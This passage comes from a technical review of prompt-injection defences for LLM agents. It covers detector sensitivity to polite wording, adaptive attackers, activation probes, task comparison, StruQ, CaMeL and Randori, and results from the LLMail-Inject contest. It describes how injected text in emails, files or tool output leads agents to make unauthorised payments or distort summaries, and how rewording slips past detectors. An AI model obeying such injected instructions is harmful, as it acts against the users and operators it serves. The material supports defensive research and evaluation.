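McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such an imbalance. It uses only the pairs whose verdict changed:

χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10.0

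If politeness made no difference, the probability of an imbalance this large would be about 0.002. The 95% interval for the rise in the miss rate is roughly 4 to 16 percentage points. The same net rise would be much weaker evidence if the detector had missed 100 attacks it previously caught and caught 80 it previously missed. The test statistic would then be 2.2, with p about 0.14, and the sensible conclusion would be that the detector reacts erratically to rewording in general.

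The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Two hundred pairs made from ten basic attacks contain much less information than 200 separate attacks, so the analysis should treat each basic attack as one unit. Testing several polite wordings of each attack would also help, because the Pennsylvania experiments on persuasion found that the effects of even supposedly neutral prompts could differ enormously.

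The test needs a larger sample of harmless messages than of attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 200 harmless messages produce about two flags, too few to reveal any effect of tone. With 5,000 pairs of harmless messages, each with a polite and a non-polite version, there would be about 50 flags per version. If polite wording lowers the flag rate for both attacks and harmless messages, the detector is using politeness as a sign of safety, and rebalancing the training data should help. If it lowers the rate only for attacks, the more likely cause is that the polite versions lack the commands the detector was relying on.

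### Attackers who adapt

A matched test measures the effect of wording chosen in advance, but a real attacker can reword an attack after seeing it fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that most of the published defences it examined, many of which had reported very low attack success, failed against attackers who adapted to them. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their training included no attacks optimised against the detector, so PromptShield's reported rates apply to attackers who do not adapt.

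An attacker who tries repeatedly can get past a detector that rarely misses. If a detector misses 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 tries has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one past it. An evaluation should therefore report the success rate for a stated number of attempts, and say whether the attacker could see the detector's scores, only its verdicts, or nothing. It should also count the attacks that both pass the detector and get the protected model to comply.

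Retraining a classifier on successful attacks fixes the weaknesses they exploited, but the attacker can then look for others. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks adapt to the defence in place, calls such retraining worthwhile but doubts that any defence based on reading content can stay ahead of attackers. The defences that held up best in its tests restrict where an agent may get the details of its actions. The argument against content-based defences is strongest when the attacker has unlimited tries and good feedback. An operator can limit both, for example by blocking accounts after repeated flags, although that does little against someone who plants text on a web page and waits.

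### Why reviewing uncertain cases misses confident errors

Reviewing only borderline scores won't catch attacks that the detector confidently scores as harmless, like those Biswas measured. If a detector misses 30 attacks in 100,000 messages and 28 of them score below 0.01, reviewers who see everything between 0.2 and the threshold can catch at most two. Extending the review to include the other 28 would also bring in most of the harmless traffic.

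Recalibrating a classifier's scores doesn't stop rewording from flipping its verdicts. *Temperature scaling*, a common method, divides every log-odds value by the same constant. Pinneri and Louizos report that it cut flips among ShieldGemma's ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%. But the method leaves each text on the same side of 0.5, so the same flips still occur, only in a different score range. It also preserves the order of the scores, so an attack that ranked below most harmless messages still does.

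A first stage can send on far more than the uncertain cases. For the design with two classifiers in sequence, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from their earlier tests. In the final design, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 times as much as the system ends up refusing. This works because the first stage doesn't block anything, so its false alarms only use some extra computing. But an attack that the probe scores low never reaches the second classifier, so a threshold chosen on old attacks could miss a new style of attack.

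A second detector that checks every message can catch some of the attacks the first one misses, provided it makes different mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data, which slightly overstates the benefit, though equal weights did nearly as well. Combining two text classifiers trained on the same lopsided examples would help much less, because both would tend to miss the same polite attacks.

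Random checks of delivered messages can measure a filter's miss rate, but they stop very few attacks. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 messages would contain an attack only about a quarter of the time. Over a longer period, the checks can also supply new training examples, provided the reviewers see the user's request as well as the suspect text.

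## Defences that check the source, the task and the action

Even a retrained classifier relies on wording that the attacker chose. Some facts about an attack are harder for the attacker to change. For example, polite wording and a plausible reason don't change the fact that an instruction came from a retrieved email or that it requests a transfer to an unknown account. A defence that relies on such facts should be less sensitive to tone.

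Wording has less effect on defences that check the source, the task and the action, but how much less depends on where they get their information. An application can track which text came from the user and which came from the inbox, because it fetched both. It can also inspect a *tool call*, the structured request a model makes to send an email or move money, before carrying it out. But some defences use word patterns or another language model to infer the task or the intended action from the suspect text, so its wording can still cause errors.

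### Comparing an email with the user's request

The email detector that gave "please" a negative weight contains a comparison of this kind. Hashmi and colleagues combine several sorts of evidence:

- A text classifier scores the email's words, and rules look for override phrases and obfuscation.
- Stage checks estimate how far the attack would get. Separate classifiers predict whether the email would pass a defence, trigger a tool call, and supply the attacker's intended address and content.
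- Action and context checks compare the user's request with the retrieved email. They look, for example, for a recipient the user never mentioned or a request to send something the user did not ask to send.

A logistic regression then combines the results into one risk score. Hashmi and colleagues set two thresholds, a lenient one for sending emails to review and a strict one for blocking them or asking the user to confirm. They chose the strict threshold to keep false positives low on NotInject, the set of harmless sentences with trigger words.

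They report accuracy as F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged messages that really are attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both are high. The table shows results at the strict threshold.

| Evidence used | F1 on BIPIA | Mean F1, five benchmarks | NVIDIA attacks caught | NotInject sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and rules | 0.182 | 0.281 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
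| All stage checks | 0.183 | 0.348 | 12.4% | 1.8% |
| Action and context checks, no stage checks | 0.735 | 0.386 | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Selected stage checks, action and context | 0.733 | 0.400 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| All stage checks, action and context | 0.732 | 0.406 | 2.3% | 2.1% |

On BIPIA, the whole improvement comes from the action and context checks. Adding stage checks made no difference there, and their small contribution to the mean is well within the variation between runs.

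The BIPIA result needs some caution. Hashmi and colleagues generated 175,000 attacks from that benchmark and only 1,200 harmless examples. If the test portion had the same proportions, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.997, so false alarms would barely affect the score. The rise in F1 from 0.183 to 0.733 would then mean that recall rose from about 10% to about 58%. We also can't tell which checks helped, because many of BIPIA's instructions are meant to change an answer and don't involve emailing a stranger. The detector's lead over five off-the-shelf detectors, none of which scored above 0.013, is less impressive because it had also been trained on other BIPIA examples.

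The earlier test in which Hashmi and colleagues replaced strings specific to the LLMail-Inject contest is better evidence that the comparison resists rewording. Recall fell by about one percentage point with action and context checks, compared with 27 points with text and rules alone. The user's request contains neither the attacker's old address nor the new one, so the mismatch remains. Hashmi and colleagues did not vary tone in this test, though, and padding an attack with words such as "please" still lowered recall when the checks were in use. The final step adds up the evidence, so a text score that suggests no attack can offset a mismatch that strongly suggests one. An operator who never wants the assistant to email a stranger without approval should make that a fixed rule, so that other evidence cannot outweigh it.

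The detector also caught only 2.33% of the attacks in NVIDIA's set, which has 1,272 synthetic attacks across nine domains and 40 tools. The action and context checks apparently made the result worse, which is unsurprising because they were written for email. An LLM judge using GPT-4.1 mini caught 75.16% of the attacks while flagging about as many NotInject sentences as the detector did, and it had a higher mean F1. The email detector scored higher on BIPIA, 0.732 to 0.625, and it runs locally without a model call for each message.

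### What the LLMail-Inject contest recorded

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, pass the defences and trigger an unauthorised tool call with the right address and content. The organisers recorded each step separately, so the data show both whether an email passed the detector and whether the model complied.

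Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps each attempt had completed. Against these adaptive attackers, text classifiers caught only 60 to 68% of attacks, while an LLM judge caught 99.4% and forced attackers to make five to six times as many attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the missed attacks partly to how closely the attack emails resembled ordinary business messages. They had calibrated the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless examples, but even that rate could produce many false alarms in a busy inbox.

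Attacks that the defences detected triggered tool calls substantially more often than those they missed. Biswas found the same trade-off when he reworded injections, but here people wrote the attacks and were trying to evade detection and trigger a tool call at the same time.

Hashmi and colleagues trained on the first phase and tested on the second. F1 for predicting a tool call was 0.077, compared with 0.527 when they mixed the phases at random. F1 for predicting complete success was zero, compared with 0.167. This suggests that random test splits can seriously overstate performance on later attacks, but changed wording probably isn't the only cause of the gap. The organisers strengthened the defences between phases and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. The same email could therefore succeed in one phase and fail in the other, and a classifier that reads only the email can't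 predict that difference.

Two later steps seemed to transfer well by F1 but not by AUROC. Once a tool call had occurred, F1 in the second phase was 0.939 for predicting whether it had the attacker's address and 0.814 for the content, but the AUROCs were only 0.625 and 0.668, not far above chance. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that these steps are easier to learn, but always answering "yes" would also give an F1 of 0.94 for the address if about 89% of the calls had it. An application doesn't need to predict the address anyway, because it can read it in the tool call.

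### Probes that respond to the point in the conversation

A probe reads activations that the model computes from the whole conversation, so it could detect a conflict between the user's request and an injected instruction. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows that the usual test cannot establish whether it does. The paper studies six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents working in banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

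In the usual test, the attack examples are moments just after the agent has read injected text, and the harmless examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two groups therefore differ in when they occur and how much the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a simple classifier to seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the words or the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

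They then built matched cases at the same point in the same task. A *clean twin* has no injection. A *look-alike* has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. A *harmless instruction* is an ordinary request to a human reader. A *plain-text attack* is the attacker's request without the formatting. They retrained the probes with all of these except the harmless instructions. The table shows the median share flagged across the six models at the default threshold.

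| Test case | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

With the usual training, the probes flagged most clean twins, which contain no injection. They had learned to recognise the kind of moment when AgentDojo's injections appear. They also picked up some signal from the injection itself, since they usually scored a real attack higher than its clean twin (median AUROC 0.87).

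Matched training removed most of the false alarms. But in new applications, the retrained probes missed 42% of the attacks without special formatting, the closest of these cases to an injection in ordinary prose. The threshold is part of the problem, because scores were lower overall there.

False alarms add work when each flag triggers a slower second check. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the usual probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to that check, and the retrained probe about 74,000. At a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the retrained probe catches 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the usual probe. Most of this gain comes from a better classifier, which caught 91% of these attacks with the old training data.

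These results all come from one benchmark that reuses the same attacker accounts within each application, so the probes may have partly memorised the accounts. Kale and Vishwanath also did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

### Comparing tasks instead of sentences

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, try to remove the wording before deciding whether an input is an injection. A language model summarises the operator's task and each task in the incoming text in two to five words. It then labels each pair as related or unrelated, and the detector flags the input if any incoming task is unrelated to the operator's. A blunt request to reveal a password and a courteous one should both become something like "reveal password", so tone does not affect the decision if the model summarises both correctly.

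Wang and colleagues' own benchmark includes emotional appeals, promised rewards, threats and fictional settings. Using GPT-5 mini, PromptSleuth missed fewer than 0.1% of the benchmark's attacks and flagged fewer than 0.1% of its harmless inputs. On AgentDojo, it missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. PromptArmor, another defence that calls a language model, missed 11.7% and flagged 3.6%. The researchers do not report separate rates for framing or any other technique. In their published examples, the injected task is unrelated to the operator's, which is the easiest case for this method.

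In the earlier example of 100,000 messages with 100 attacks, a detector with the AgentDojo rates would catch about 97 attacks and flag about 2,400 harmless messages. PromptSleuth took only 1.8 seconds on average with GPT-4.1 mini, but it flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs on its own benchmark, mainly because the model treated task-like passages in the data as instructions. Using GPT-5 mini largely fixed this but took 13.6 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for a minimal query to the same model.

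The method also uses whether tasks are related to judge whether they are authorised. A user with two unconnected errands may get a false alarm, while an injected task that resembles the permitted one may pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the second problem with an example in which the user wants the cheapest hotel and the injected request is to book the most expensive. The method can summarise both as "book hotel". A more detailed summary would separate them, but it would also retain more of the attacker's wording and cause the method to flag more harmless variation.

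### Separate channels for instructions and data

A developer can train the protected model to treat instructions differently according to where they appear, instead of screening the text. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) borrow the idea from databases, where programmers prevent a similar attack by passing the command and the data separately. Their front end puts the instruction and the data in two sections, divided by reserved markers. It deletes exact copies of those markers from the data, but slightly altered ones can still get through.

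The markers alone would not make a model ignore instructions in the data, so Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned it. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to any data section and kept the answer to the original instruction as the target. The added instructions were ordinary ones from the same training set, so nothing in their wording marked them as malicious, and the model had to learn which section to obey.

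Chen and colleagues tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama and Mistral. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against the undefended models and at most 2% of the time against the defended ones. These figures measure how often the models complied with the attacks, not how often attacks were detected, because there was no detector. The defence had little effect on the models' usefulness. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the defended Llama model's answers were preferred to a reference model's 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% without the defence, and Mistral's rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

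Automated attacks that adapted to each example did better. One method still succeeded 9% of the time against Llama and 36% against Mistral, and another, which needs access to the model's internals, succeeded in more than half of cases. Of the injections that the first method produced against the defended models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the operator's task. Models seem to keep to the boundary between sections more easily when an instruction in the data is out of place.

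Nearly all the tests injected the same harmless order to print a fixed phrase, so they provide little evidence about pretexts. Later results are less encouraging. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with a more general version of the same idea, but it carried out 25% to 75% of Rashidi's injections, depending on the framing. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection. The model complied with 32% of them, compared with fewer than 5% of attacks on older benchmarks.

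### Controlling tools and the flow of data

CaMeL limits what can happen if untrusted text fools a model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes CaMeL's design. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a name or an amount. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its origin and checks a policy before every tool call.

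If a user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program contains no payment step. An instruction hidden in a transaction's description can't add one, whether it is worded as an order, a polite request or a plausible story. If the task involves a payment, injected text could still change the amount or the recipient, and the policy has to catch that by checking where the value came from.

The two parts of the defence have very different drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with nine kinds of injection, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The last column combines their results for easy and hard attacks and covers only runs that finished.

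| System | Protected model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |

Separating the planner from the untrusted text alone stopped about 99% of these attacks. The policy checks stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of completed tasks, because many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read. The exact size of that loss is uncertain with only 16 tasks. The resistance rates somewhat overstate how well the design resists attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, a normal plan would never include the tool or file the attacker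 needed.

Randori keeps its checks on but lets the planner declare, before it reads any untrusted text, that the program may use certain data anyway. Garby and colleagues call this *endorsement*. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Garby and colleagues found ways for secret information to escape CaMeL's tracking, and proved with a machine-checked proof that their own tracking has no such gaps. The proof doesn't protect against a planner that endorses too much.

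The planner has to write its program before seeing any tool output, so developers must document the format of every output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job. Planning ahead is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a similar design retained up to 57% of the performance of larger commercial models on such tasks.

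### Verifying permission outside the model

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection when the user tells the false story, as in the logs that Cisco Talos recovered. A model that reads only the conversation has no independent evidence of who owns a server or who approved a test.

The application often has records that help show whether an action is permitted, such as who is logged in, which servers that customer has registered and whether a manager has approved the work. It should keep these records where the conversation cannot alter them, look them up when the model attempts the action and refuse the tool call if the permission is missing. Leaving the check to the agent is unreliable, since the agents in He and colleagues' simulations rarely checked.

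*Bounded Agents* (2026) places such a check in the tool layer. One of its tests inserts the malicious tool call directly, as if an injection had already succeeded, so the injection's wording plays no part and the result depends mainly on whether the layer blocks the action. Some actions need a person's approval, and with simulated approval the system's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks was 8.6 percentage points lower. The simulation can't show how carefully real people would read the requests. At a minimum, the approval screen should take the recipient and amount from the tool call rather than from the model's description of the call, which an attacker may have influenced.

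Checking only whether an agent has permission to use a tool is not enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injection can still get it to send sensitive data in a plausible message. The application also has to check who will receive the data and where the data came from.

These controls can work alongside a detector. Munirathinam notes that a detector estimates whether incoming text is an attack, while runtime controls limit what a compromised model can do. But a permission check needs information to check a request against. If a user claims to be a doctor and asks for dangerous advice, the answer involves no tool call, and a general chatbot may have no record of the user's profession.

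### Harmful actions that resemble the user's task

Both of Randori's failures involved the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Because the user had authorised a payment based on that file, the injected task would match the user's task when the two were compared, and the tool call would be of the expected kind.

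Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack but also blocks legitimate versions of the same task. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's original evaluation had the same failure and argue that it shows a limit of tracking where data came from. Tone hardly matters here because a fraudulent invoice can be worded exactly like a real one.

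A fixed plan can also contain choices that depend on untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes attacks in which a misleading screen makes the second model return a value that sends the program down the path the attacker wants. Every step on that path is in the approved plan, but together the steps do not serve the user.

Some injections work without making the model call a tool. If a user asks for a summary and hidden text distorts it, the model's only output is the summary the user asked for. Many of Biswas's attacks were of this kind. Checks on tool calls can't catch them, so the application must rely on the model's resistance or on a detector that reads the text.

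For payments, the application can use facts from outside the conversation. It can compare the account with the supplier's existing record, limit the amount, and confirm a changed account through a phone number already on file. These ordinary fraud controls also delay legitimate payments to new suppliers.
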